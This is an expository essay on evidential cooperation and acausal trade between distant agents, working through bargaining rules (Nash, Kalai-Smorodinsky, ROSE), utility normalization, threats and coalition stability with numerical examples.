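Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. To reach such an outcome here, Alice and Bob must spend the same amount, *y*, on Bob's values. Alice then gets 15 − 2*y* and Bob gets 2√(2*y*). Alice does better than she would under selfish play if *y* is below 2.5, and Bob does if *y* is above 1.25. Both gain from any value in between, but Alice prefers lower values and Bob prefers higher ones. At *y* = 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gets 3.16. At *y* = 2.5, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4.47.

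### Why everyone has to use the same weights

Suppose Nora wants to rank outcomes in a way that respects everyone's values. A modest requirement is that if everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, she should rank it at least as high. The economist John Harsanyi showed that a compromise utility function with this property must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions. His theorem doesn't specify the weights, so Nora could even give all the weight to her own utility function.

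Oesterheld wanted everyone to maximize the same sum because weights biased towards one's own values can waste gains. Suppose Nora and Tomas can each take 10 units of utility for themselves or give the other 11. If both weight the two utilities equally, both give, and each gets 11. If each weights their own utility a fifth more than the other's, both keep the 10. Oesterheld was moderately confident that biased weights always waste gains in this way, but he had no formal proof.

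Treutlein later proved it for additively separable utilities, assuming that agents can trade one value off against another smoothly. The proof depends on the rate at which each agent can convert one kind of utility into the other. An agent who maximizes a weighted sum keeps shifting resources until this rate matches her weights. Suppose Nora counts one unit of her own utility as equal to three of Tomas's. She stops helping him when giving up one more unit of hers would add only three to his. Tomas weights the two equally, so he stops when giving up one more unit of his would add only one to hers.

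They could both still do better. If Nora gives up one more unit, Tomas gains three. If Tomas then gives up two, Nora gains two, and each is one unit ahead. The amounts have to be small because the rates change as resources move. The agents can make a trade like this whenever their rates differ, so they capture all the gains only if they use the same weights. The exception is an agent whose options have a kink, where slightly different weights can lead to the same act.

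Conversely, for every Pareto optimal outcome, there are weights that would lead agents to it. In the example with Alice and Bob, agents who count Bob's utility *w* times as heavily as Alice's will each spend *w*²/2 on him, so mutually beneficial deals correspond to weights between about 1.58 and 2.24. So agents who know that they should all maximize the same weighted sum still don't know which weights to use.

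### Putting utilities on a common scale

Agents who want to add up their utilities with equal weights first have to put them on a common scale, because utility has no natural unit. If Nora multiplied all her utilities by 100, she would make the same choices, but her values would count a hundred times as much in an unweighted sum. Choosing the scale therefore amounts to choosing the weights. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, takes the scales as given and calls a deal fair if both sides gain the same amount.

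A common method, range normalization, sets each agent's worst possible outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Oesterheld criticizes it because some agents may do worse under it than with no compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar give equal weight to each other's preferences, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's preferences and gets very little back.

The method can also fail when both agents are equally rich. Suppose one cares mostly about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable, while the other only sorts outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can make a large difference on the second agent's scale but very little on the first's, so the compromise nearly always favours the second. If she adopts the method because she knows it favours her, her choice is poor evidence that agents who know it harms them will adopt it too.

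Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though he admits this idea is underspecified. Comparing gains again requires a common scale, but an error in that scale would now affect only how agents divide the gains, not whether everyone gains. He also thinks the gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. Otherwise, someone with very common values has little reason to join a compromise that already includes others who share them.

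He considers variance normalization one promising line of research. This method rescales utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives all participants the same voting power.

Treutlein objects that variance normalization can leave someone worse off too. In his example, two players each choose between two acts, and each player's utility is the sum of what the two chosen acts give them.

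| Act | Utility for player 1 | Utility for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first act | 0 | −3 |
| Player 1, second act | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2, first act | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2, second act | −3 | 2 |

If both players maximize only their own utility, they choose their first acts and get 0 each. Their utilities have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so variance normalization gives them equal weight. The sum of their utilities is then highest when player 1 switches to his second act. He then gets −1 instead of 0, while player 2 gets 3, so player 1 has no reason to agree to this compromise.

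The example is a little unfair to variance normalization. Player 2's selfish act is already the best she can do for player 1, so no rule could have made him better off. But the objection still applies when both agents could gain from a deal. Suppose Nora has 9 units and Tomas has 1, and an agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of what each of them spends on that agent's values. The two utility functions are mirror images, so normalizing by range or by variance gives them equal weight, and both agents split their resources evenly. Compared with each spending only on their own values, Nora's utility falls from 3 to 2.83, while Tomas's rises from 1 to 2.83. If both had spent 77% of their resources on Nora's values, they would each have gained, with utilities of 3.51 for Nora and 1.92 for Tomas.

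Perhaps Nora should have agreed to equal weights before she knew that she would be the rich one. Oesterheld recommends choosing weights from such a prior standpoint, and gives the example of two agents who will share control of a distant cake machine. The machine makes either only strawberry cake or only vanilla, and the agents don't yet know which. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each agent can press one button to send herself some cake, or another to send the other agent 20% more.

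Suppose the smaller amount is one cake, worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other, and both flavours are equally likely. If the agents always serve themselves, each expects 1.5. If they always serve each other, each expects 1.8. If they maximise the sum of their utilities without rescaling them, all the cake goes to whichever agent prefers the flavour, and each expects 2.2. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the agent who prefers strawberry gets nothing from the agreement and would rather have kept her own cake. So both agents do best to commit to the weights before they learn which flavour the machine makes.

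Treutlein replies that even an agent who reasons this way has some prior beliefs, and will reject the compromise if those beliefs lead it to expect a loss. Both agents expect to gain from the cake agreement when they make it, so neither has this reason to reject it. But a normalization rule chosen without regard to anyone's gains might leave some agents expecting to lose.

### The Nash bargaining solution

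Treutlein therefore suggests that agents pick an outcome directly and let the weights follow from it. Economists have studied how to do this since 1950, when John Nash published his theory of bargaining. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what would happen without a compromise. The examples here assume that everyone would then serve only their own values.

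For Alice and Bob, the product to maximize is

(15 − 2*y* − 10) × (2√(2*y*) − √10).

The product of their gains is highest, at 0.89, when each spends about 1.85 units (*y*) on Bob's values. It is 0.60 if each spends 1.5 and 0.62 if each spends 2.2. At the maximum, Alice spends about 8.15 of her 10 units on her own values, and Bob spends about 3.15 of his 5 on hers. Her utility is then about 11.3, a gain of 1.31, and his is about 3.84, a gain of 0.68. They would reach the same outcome if both maximized Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's.

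Multiplying the gains avoids the problem of scale. If Alice multiplied her utilities by 100, the product would be 100 times as large for every deal, so the same deal would still have the largest product. Because the product is zero when either player gains nothing, the solution leaves both better off whenever that is possible.

Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies all of these conditions:

- Nobody does worse than at the disagreement point.
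- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Rescaling somebody's utility function doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
- Only the players' options and payoffs matter, not their names.
- If some of the outcomes that the rule didn't select become unavailable, it still selects the same one.

The economist Terje Lensberg showed that a different condition can replace the last one, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under Lensberg's condition, if some players leave with their agreed payoffs fixed and the rest renegotiate, those who remain should arrive at the same payoffs as before. Treutlein finds this condition very appealing for a compromise among many agents.

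Models of haggling also support the Nash solution. In the best-known one, based on work by Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is some chance that the talks collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the agreement that rational players reach approaches the Nash solution. Nora and Tomas can't haggle, so for them this is only indirect support, showing that people who start from a different question can arrive at the same rule.

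### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that depends on how well each player could have done. As Treutlein defines it, each player's ideal is their highest payoff in any feasible outcome, and the solution gives all players the same fraction of the gain needed to reach their ideal.

Alice's ideal is 15, which she would get if both agents spent everything on her. Bob's is about 7.63. The largest common fraction they can achieve is 19%, which gives Alice about 10.96 and Bob about 4.02. Bob does better than under the Nash solution because the rule takes into account outcomes that would be very good for him but that Alice would never accept. Economists often count only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than without a deal. The ideals are then 12.5 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob, and the result, about 11.30 and 3.85, is almost the same as under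 the Nash solution.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with the condition that if new options raise one player's ideal and leave the others' ideals unchanged, that player shouldn't end up with less. Some people consider it fairer than the Nash solution, which can violate this condition.

Treutlein thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is less suitable for ECL than the Nash solution, partly because of how it treats agents who share the same values. Suppose two players have identical values, a third has different ones, and cooperation would give them one extra unit of utility to divide between the two value systems. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each value system half. If the first two players had wanted different things, each of the three would have received a third, so the two lose out by having the same values. The Nash solution gives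 their shared values two thirds, because it maximizes the product of all three players' gains, and the gain to the shared values appears twice in that product.

When players are counted separately in a large population, the result shouldn't depend on how finely someone divides agents into types. The version that Treutlein uses for ECL raises each type's gain to a power equal to the type's prior probability, a weighting that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten derived in 1972. With this weighting, splitting a type into two identical halves doesn't change the result.

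In one of his examples, three quarters of all agents hold one set of values and a quarter hold another, everybody knows this, and returns grow with the square root of the resources spent. Without a compromise, the average agent produces 0.75 units for the common values and 0.25 for the rare ones. Under the weighted Nash solution, every agent, including those who hold the rare values, spends about 85% of their resources on the common values and the rest on the rare ones, which raises the averages to 0.92 and 0.39. The minority still gains proportionally more, about 55% compared with 23% for the majority, because the majority previously spent nothing on the minority's values.

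### When others probably share one's values

The agents in that example all agree about how common each type is. But Nora and Tomas, like the paperclip-lovers and staple-lovers, may each think their own type is more common. Treutlein studies a symmetrical case with two types and very many agents, in which each agent assigns probability *p* to any other agent sharing her type. The Nash solution then weights the two types' expected utilities equally.

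Although everyone maximizes the same equally weighted sum, each agent spends more resources on their own values whenever *p* is above one half. The actions of Nora's type count with weight *p* in that type's expected utility, but with weight 1 − *p* in the other type's, because the other type thinks that agents like her are less common.

How much the two sides gain depends on how quickly returns diminish. With the square-root returns considered earlier, each type's proportional gain over having no compromise (with *p* now the weight on its own type) is

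√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)) / *p* − 1.

If the value is the natural logarithm of the amount spent, and each agent has *r* units to spend, the gain is

[*p* ln(*pr*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)*r*)] / (*p* ln *r*) − 1.

| Probability *p* of meeting one's own type | Square root: share given, gain | Logarithm, 100 units: share given, gain | Logarithm, a billion units: share given, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50%, 41% | 50%, 70% | 50%, 93% |
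| 0.75 | 10%, 5% | 25%, 17% | 25%, 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.2%, 0.6% | 10%, 3% | 10%, 9% |

The square-root column shows the "double decrease" again. Armstrong's own example has one agent on each side. Suppose Nora loses little by helping Tomas at first but more as she helps further, so that once she has given him *x* units, she loses *x* times what he gains from the next small amount. If both are sure that the other exists, they stop at one unit. Each loses half a unit and receives one, for a gain of a half. If each instead thinks the other exists only with probability *q*, both stop at *q* units and lose *q*²/2. With probability *q*, the other exists and provides *q*, so the expected gain is *q*² − *q*²/2, or *q*²/2. When *q* halves, the gain falls to a quarter.

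With logarithmic returns, agents cut their spending on the other type's values much less than with square-root returns. When *p* is 0.9, Nora weights her own values nine times as heavily as the other type's. She spends 81 times as much on her own values if returns are square-root, the square of that ratio, but only nine times as much if they are logarithmic. The smaller share also achieves more with logarithmic returns, where a tenth of a billion units produces 89% of what the full billion would. With square-root returns, 1.2% of an agent's resources produces 11% of what all of them would.

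As *r* grows, the logarithmic gain approaches (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 100%, 33% and 11% for the three probabilities in the table. So when the other type is rare, the gain is roughly proportional to the chance of meeting it, rather than to its square. At *p* = 0.9, the compromise benefits each type as much as having 1.2% more resources and no compromise would in the square-root case, and as much as having seven times the resources would in the logarithmic case with a billion units.

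These large gains depend on where the scale starts. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so in this model the first unit spent on a value achieves nothing, and *r* measures how far an agent's resources exceed that minimum. Trade stops only when the other type's share, (1 − *p*)*r*, falls to a single unit. That happens when the chance of meeting the other type is one in a billion if the agent has a billion units, but one in a hundred if it has 100.

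Nobody knows which of the two curves, if either, describes what distant agents care about. In a later part of *Acausal trade*, Armstrong calls the cost formula behind the double decrease "obviously unrealistic". In his example of a perfect trade, one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and both make green staples. Each agent then gives up almost nothing by helping the other, so even a small chance that a partner exists might be reason enough to help.

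### A rule that strangers could settle on

Agents who can't communicate sometimes coordinate on an option because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options in 1960, and people now call them focal points or Schelling points. Oesterheld illustrates their value with a variant of Hofstadter's billion-dollar puzzle, in which twenty people receive letters and everyone who replies wins the prize, but only if exactly five reply. When nothing distinguishes the recipients, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 20, and everyone decides before looking at their own number that 1 to 5 should reply, they succeed every time. Choosing 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 would work equally well if everyone did it, but nobody would expect the others to think of those numbers.

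Many focal points on Earth are conventions, like driving on the right, but there are no conventions between universes. A rule for Nora and Tomas would have to stand out to anyone who thought carefully about the problem, whatever they valued. It would also have to leave everyone better off, because agents who expect to lose from a rule won't adopt it. And Nora would have to choose it for reasons that Tomas shares, not because it favours her values.

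Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could meet this standard. The rule is short, it follows from conditions that many reasoners might accept, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of scale. He also notes that Google Scholar searches find more than ten times as many papers on Nash bargaining models as on Kalai-Smorodinsky ones. He concedes that Nash's fame and head start may explain some of this, but expects that reasoners elsewhere would also discover the Nash solution first, because maximizing a product is so simple.

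The number of papers is weak evidence about other civilizations, because the economists who wrote them had all read Nash. The underlying inference is that if Treutlein looks for plausible conditions and finds them, others will find the same ones. He describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility with no game-theoretic analysis behind it.

Even agents who choose the same rule may apply it to different estimates of what others value and can do. The Nash solution helps here because small changes in the players' options or the disagreement point change the outcome only slightly. But when returns don't diminish, each agent may know the right outcome and still not know what to do.

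Suppose Nora and Tomas can each produce any pair of payoffs, one for each of them, that adds up to 1, even if one payoff is negative. The rule says each should end up with 1 in total. They could both produce 0.5 for Nora and 0.5 for Tomas, or each could produce 2 for themselves and −1 for the other. If Nora chooses the second option while Tomas chooses the first, she gets 2.5 and he gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 he would have had without a deal. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare in practice and thinks agents could often settle on the most symmetrical option.

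He leaves open how much agents would lose by choosing different rules. The loss is tiny for Alice and Bob. If Alice follows the Nash solution and Bob follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as Treutlein defines it, she spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and he spends 2.02 on hers. Alice gets 11.13 and Bob gets 3.93, which is about a thousandth of a unit less than he would get if they split the same total spending evenly.

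Even if Alice and Bob each insist on the mutually beneficial deal that is best for themselves, Alice spends 1.25 and Bob spends 2.5. Their payoffs are then 11.25 and 3.82, still better than the 10 and 3.16 they get from selfish play, and the mismatch lowers Bob's payoff by less than 0.06. This fits Oesterheld's view that agents can get many of the benefits with only an ordinary sense of fairness. That matters because nobody can write down a precise utility function for a distant stranger, or even for themselves.

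Steeply diminishing returns make the mismatch harmless in this case, because each agent's spending changes only a little when their weights do. With fixed returns, a small difference in weights can reverse a decision. Suppose again that Nora and Tomas can each take 10 units or give the other 11. If Tomas follows a rule that weights them equally, and Nora follows one that gives her utility a fifth more weight than his, he gives 11 and she takes 10. She gets 21 in total and he gets nothing, although he would have had 10 if neither had tried to compromise.

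## Whether the whole population would stay in the agreement

The Nash bargaining solution measures gains from the disagreement point, so moving that point changes the deal. The examples so far assume that without a deal, everyone would serve only their own values. But Nora and Tomas never hold talks that could break down, and Treutlein finds it unclear what "no deal" should mean for them. Even if this were clear, some agents might prefer a smaller deal among themselves to one that includes everybody.

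### Fallbacks chosen as threats

In 1953, Nash published a second theory of bargaining, in which the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each picks a fallback, and the outcome is the Nash solution calculated from those fallbacks. The threat point is the pair of fallbacks at which neither player could get a better final deal by changing only their own. Because the players then reach a deal, they never carry out their fallbacks and choose them only for their effect on the terms.

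Treutlein gives an example that amounts to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player, here called Tomas, has a third option that harms the other, Nora. Nora's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Tomas cooperates | Tomas defects | Tomas harms Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Nora defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both are selfish, both defect and get 3. Tomas has no selfish reason to harm Nora, because he always does better by defecting. If (3, 3) is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 4.

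If they choose their fallbacks strategically, Tomas picks harming Nora and she picks defecting, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The best deal then has Nora always cooperating and Tomas cooperating with some probability *c*, which gives her 2 + 2*c* and him 5 − *c*. The product of their gains is (5 + 2*c*)(3 − *c*), which is highest when *c* is ¼. Nora gets 2.5 and Tomas gets 4.75. (Treutlein reports the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but those numbers are the gains over the threat point.)

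Neither Tomas nor Nora can do better by changing only their own fallback. Tomas would get 4 if he switched his to defecting, and Nora would get 2 if she switched hers to cooperating. Yet Nora gets less from this deal than the 3 she would get if both defected.

The game isn't quite additively separable, because Nora's cooperation is worth nothing to Tomas if he is harming her and 2 otherwise. But if we change his payoff for harming a cooperator from 2 to 4, the game becomes additive and the solution stays the same. So the problem can also arise for agents in separate universes.

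The equilibrium condition doesn't rule this deal out either. Treutlein proves that the Nash solution based on the threat point is always a dependency equilibrium. The proof works like the one for compromises that improve on selfish play, except that players take refusing as evidence that the others are carrying out their threats. If Nora believes that refusing would be evidence that Tomas is harming her, she expects −3 from refusing and prefers the deal, which gives her 2.5.

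### Whether threats count between agents who never meet

Nash also derived the threat point from axioms, one of which is that a player can't benefit from having fewer options. If distant reasoners might settle on the Nash solution because its axioms are appealing, they might settle on the threat point for the same reason. Treutlein acknowledges this possibility, although Nash's axioms treat fallbacks as separate from ordinary acts and don't carry over directly to ECL.

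The pseudonymous writer Diffractor rejects this kind of axiom in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, because a player can be better off with fewer options. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If she had a wheel, her opponent would demand that she swerve some of the time.

Diffractor was criticizing the CoCo value, a related rule for games in which players can pay each other. Under that rule, if Tomas acquires an option that he doesn't care about but that Nora would pay $1,000 to avoid, he can demand $500 for not using it. So anyone who expects others to follow the rule has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting them.

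Diffractor would instead use fallbacks that the players would want to carry out if talks failed. Tomas's threat fails this test, because he would lose a unit by harming Nora and made the threat only because he expected her to give in. Diffractor suggests a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, but admits that a game can have many of these, with no obvious way to choose among them. Agents with additively separable utilities avoid this problem. Ties aside, each has one act that is best for her own values whatever the others do, so selfish play is the only correlated equilibrium.

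One reader of Diffractor's post argues that threats can make sense for agents who follow updateless or functional decision theory. These agents choose policies, and if Nora would comply with a threat, Tomas's best policy may be to harm her unless she complies, because he never has to carry it out. But Nora can choose a policy too. If hers is to ignore threats, Tomas gains nothing from his, so each of them would like to commit first.

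Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and that if someone threatens them anyway, they shouldn't use the threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains. He also says that humans often can't credibly commit to carrying out a threat. He isn't sure how these points apply to ECL, but thinks it plausible that threats matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining.

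Two further reasons support his view. First, a threat works only if its target knows about it. Tomas can't send Nora a message, so she would have to predict his threat from a detailed model of him, and he would have to expect her to. That is possible in acausal trade between very capable agents, but agents who rely on similarity alone know much less about each other. Second, if Tomas reasons superrationally, his own threat would be bad news for him, because it would be evidence that any agents who can harm what he values are making threats too.

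Refusing to give in to threats requires knowing which demands are threats, and that depends on the disagreement point. In Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016), a demand is extortion only if giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default outcome and carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than the default. Tomas's demand is extortion if the default is selfish play, because Nora ends up with 2.5 instead of 3. Now suppose Tomas says he will defect unless Nora gives him better terms. This also looks like a threat if the default is mutual cooperation, but if the default is selfish play, he is only withholding a favour.

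In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong contrasts an extorter, who will hurt you unless you give him something, with someone who will wreck a deal you both want unless you improve your offer. He again traces the difference to the default.

### A rule that gives threats less weight

Treutlein suggests that future work look at the "ROSE value" (random-order surplus extraction), a bargaining rule that resists threats, which Diffractor proposed in 2022. The rule is easiest to understand when players can pay each other and only one of them has a choice of actions. Suppose Nora can only offer money, while Tomas can do one of three things.

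| Tomas's act | Tomas gets | Nora gets |
|---|---|---|
| Serve himself | 10 | 0 |
| Help Nora | 8 | 6 |
| Harm Nora | 9 | −50 |

Helping produces the largest total, 14, so Tomas helps under every rule considered here. The rules differ in how much Nora pays him. If Nora and Tomas split the gains evenly starting from his threat to harm her, she pays 28.5, which leaves him with 36.5 and her with −22.5. If they split the gains evenly starting from selfish play, she pays 4, which leaves him with 12 and her with 2. Under the ROSE value, his ability to harm her doesn't affect the payment. She pays 2, just enough to give him the 10 he could get by serving himself, and is left with 4.

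When both players have a choice of acts, the ROSE value is calculated by supposing that one of them moves first. The first player expects the second to respond selfishly unless paid, so she chooses her act and pays him just enough to give the response that produces the largest total. The second player then proposes the pair of acts that is best overall, guarantees her what she would have got, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders. Suppose Tomas has a button that destroys some of Nora's utility. Pressing it reduces what she could get by responding selfishly, so he could pay her less, but it also reduces the total by the same amount, so he gains nothing.

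The rule is weaker against conditional threats, which hurt Nora only if she responds in a way that Tomas dislikes. Two agents with additively separable utilities can't make such threats, because what Tomas does adds the same amount to Nora's utility whatever she does. But agents in separate universes can't pay each other. Without money, the rule needs an exchange rate between their utilities, and a single bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions. Nora and Tomas would again have to guess which solution the other has in mind.

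The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a different remedy for conflicts between AI systems, called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. They can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power. That would reduce the damage if Tomas carried out his threat, but it wouldn't get Nora a better deal.

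### When two agents would do better alone

In a bargaining model, either everyone accepts the deal or it fails and everyone carries out their fallback. In ECL, a few agents could also cooperate with one another and ignore the rest. Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses this problem informally. Treutlein later analysed it formally, assuming for simplicity that the agents know one another's values and options. He calls a compromise stable if it is in the core, which means that no subgroup could make all its members better off by acting alone.

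One of his examples has three agents, the third here called Ines. Each agent chooses one of the options below or divides their effort between them. An agent's total is the sum of what all three provide.

| Option | Nora gets | Tomas gets | Ines gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora serves herself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomas serves himself | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nora or Tomas serves the two of them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
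| Nora or Tomas serves all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ines serves herself | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ines serves the other two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If everyone acts selfishly, each agent gets 3. The Nash solution gives Nora and Tomas 4.33 each and Ines 5.67. Nora and Tomas produce this outcome by each devoting two thirds of their effort to all three agents and one third to just the two of them, while Ines, who gains the most, serves only herself.

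Nora and Tomas can do better without Ines. If both serve only the two of them, they get 5 each, and Ines gets the 3 she provides for herself. The Nash solution is therefore unstable. Using the threat point wouldn't help, because here it is the same as selfish play. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, as Treutlein defines it, gives Nora and Tomas 4.5 each and Ines 5, so the pair would still prefer to leave.

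Ines does so well because the bargaining model in effect gives her a veto. If she refuses, the outcome is the disagreement point, where Nora and Tomas go back to serving only themselves, as though they couldn't cooperate without her. She has no such veto under the core, because Nora and Tomas can cooperate without her. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core because no group could do better for all its members.

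### When the pair's deal hurts the third agent

In that example, Ines gets as much from the pair's deal as from selfish play. Treutlein's next example changes the numbers so that the deal leaves her worse off.

| Option | Nora gets | Tomas gets | Ines gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora serves herself | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tomas serves himself | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nora or Tomas serves an aim the two share | 4 | 4 | 0 |
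| Nora or Tomas serves all three | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Ines serves herself | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Ines happens to benefit from what Nora and Tomas do for themselves, so selfish play gives Nora and Tomas 5 each and Ines 15. If Nora and Tomas serve all three agents, they get 6 each and Ines gets 17. This is better for everyone than selfish play, and it is also the Nash bargaining solution with selfish play as the disagreement point. But if Nora and Tomas serve only the aim they share, they get 8 each and Ines gets 5.

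Treutlein shows that no outcome here is both stable and at least as good for everyone as selfish play. He argues that Nora and Tomas would each need at least 8 and Ines at least 15, which is impossible. Stability requires slightly less than this, because the pair leaves only if both members gain, so only one of them has to get at least 8. The other needs at least 5, which she or he can get alone. His conclusion still holds, because Nora and Tomas would together need at least 13, and they can get at most about 12.67 between them when Ines gets 15.

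Any rule that guarantees everyone their selfish payoff produces an unstable outcome in this case. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using selfish play as the disagreement point. Ines can count on 15 only if Nora and Tomas don't cooperate with each other, and they have a strong reason to cooperate.

### A weaker fallback that leaves room for stability

What a group can achieve on its own depends on what outsiders do. Diffractor runs into the same difficulty when extending bargaining rules to many players, because the outsiders might fight one another, work together or form teams of their own.

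Treutlein assumes that outsiders may form any group and make any compromise that is Pareto optimal for its members, but that they don't harm anyone just to punish them. He also assumes that each outsider provides each other agent with the least it would under any such compromise. This is pessimistic, because an outsider may not be able to treat everyone that badly at once. He proves that under these assumptions, the core is never empty if utilities are additively separable.

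The proof relies on a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. Suppose there are three agents and a list of payoffs, one for each agent, that every pair could secure for its own two members. Scarf's theorem implies that a stable outcome exists if all three agents together can always match such payoffs, and if the same holds for other overlapping sets of groups.

1. Let each agent spend half of her effort on what she would do in one of her pairs and half on what she would do in the other.
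2. Nora then gets half of what Tomas would provide as her partner, plus half of what he would provide as Ines's partner. The same goes for what Ines provides.
3. What Tomas provides as Ines's partner is at least the pessimistic figure that Nora used for him when she considered pairing with Ines.
4. Nora therefore gets at least the average of what her two pairs could secure for her, and so do the others.

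Step 3 can fail if Nora assumes that outsiders will be selfish. In the second example, Ines expects 5 each from Nora and Tomas when she considers acting alone, but if those two were partners, they would give her nothing.

Treutlein uses the same pessimistic figures to define a new disagreement point. Each agent's fallback is the most she can provide for herself, plus the least that each of the others might provide for her. In the second example, Ines's fallback drops from 15 to 5, and the disagreement point becomes (5, 5, 5). The pair's outcome, (8, 8, 5), is stable and leaves nobody below their fallback.

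The theorem guarantees only that some stable outcome gives everyone at least their fallback. Treutlein overstates this by describing the new disagreement point as one that guarantees a stable bargaining solution. Measured from (5, 5, 5), the Nash solution is (7, 7, 11), but Nora and Tomas could still leave and get 8 each. In the first example, the new point is (3, 3, 3), as before, so the Nash solution stays unstable. The agents would still need a rule for finding a stable outcome.

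The agents can get a stable result by starting from a disagreement point that is already in the core, since any outcome at least as good for everyone is then stable too. But they would have to agree on that starting point. Treutlein leaves open which stable outcome they should choose, and whether one always exists if some agents' utilities aren't additively separable.

### What leaving would consist of

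Nora belongs to a universal compromise only in the sense that she serves everyone's values at home and takes this as evidence that others do too. Unlike a country leaving a treaty, she has nobody to notify if she leaves. To leave with Tomas, she would start serving only her values and his. They form a pair only if her doing so is evidence that he does the same.

In the first example, Nora gets 4.33 under the Nash solution. Suppose she leaves to serve only herself and Tomas, and he does the same with probability *π* but otherwise serves only himself. She then expects 2.5 + 2.5*π*, so she gains by leaving only if *π* is at least 0.73. The definition of the core in effect sets *π* at 1, because it assumes that a group can act together whenever all its members would gain. The proof that the universal compromise is a dependency equilibrium uses a *π* of 0, since it treats any departure as evidence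 that everyone else has turned selfish. An unstable compromise can therefore survive if Nora thinks that leaving would end Tomas's cooperation as well as everyone else's.

It is also unclear whether Nora can stop her decisions from being correlated with Ines's. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, someone suggests that a civilization that breaks its promises would "decorrelate" itself from those that keep theirs. A reader doubts that a civilization can decorrelate itself from another in its own reference class. If Nora and Ines decide alike because they reason alike, their choices remain correlated even if Nora leaves, because her leaving is evidence that Ines would leave too.

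Oesterheld's warning about refusing to help those who can't repay applies here too. It doesn't apply to the three-agent examples, which have no agent more powerful than Nora who could drop her in turn, but a large universe may contain many such agents.

An updateless agent might stay for another reason. Suppose the three agents' payoffs are comparable, and Nora has to choose a policy before learning which of the three she is. In the first example, she would get 4.78 on average from the Nash solution and 4.33 from the pair's deal. In the second, she would get 9.67 on average from serving all three and 7 from the pair's deal. She would therefore commit to the universal compromise in both cases. But this requires her to set aside what she knows about her own values, which many updateless agents may be unwilling to do.

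If the universal compromise isn't stable, Treutlein expects agents to have difficulty finding their coalitions. They would have to settle on the members as well as the terms, and even twenty value systems can form more than a million different groups of two or more. Nora might serve one group's values while the agents she counts on serve another's.

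## How agents without contact could arrive at the same terms

Even if Nora knew every compromise that would be stable, she would need some way to arrive at the same one as Tomas.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Acausal trade* describes how very capable agents might arrive at the same terms without contact. One such agent, Nora, first estimates which other agents are likely to exist. She can expect some of them to be highly intelligent, because intelligence helps with almost any goal. She then works out what each one wants, what it can do and how it decides, either by simulating it, reasoning about its design or noticing that it thinks as she does. She also works out what it would conclude about her. Finally, she does favours for the agents she expects to return them, and puts more effort into those that are more likely to exist.

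In the entry's example, one agent mostly needs time to achieve its goal and another mostly needs space. Suppose each is equally likely to be in a universe rich in time or one rich in space, and that a universe yields 10 units for the goal it suits or 1 unit for the other. If both agents serve only their own goals, each expects 5.5 units. If each serves whichever goal its universe suits, each expects 10. An agent that knows it is in the wrong kind of universe still has a reason to take part, because it gives up 1 unit and expects 5 from the other agent.

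Both agents have to predict each other well enough. If one of them would defect anyway and the other can tell, neither cooperates. Nora also can't plan to back out at the last moment, because anyone who models her well will foresee it.

Some critics think Nora has nothing to base her predictions on. In an online discussion in 2026, one objected that nobody has given her a description of Tomas to simulate, and that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe. Another compared acausal trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection to the wager is that any number of rival gods might punish them for that belief. Similarly, for every agent who would reward Nora for some act, there may be another who would penalize her for it. Weighting her favours by probability helps only if she can tell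 which agents are more likely, and Buhler doubts that she can.

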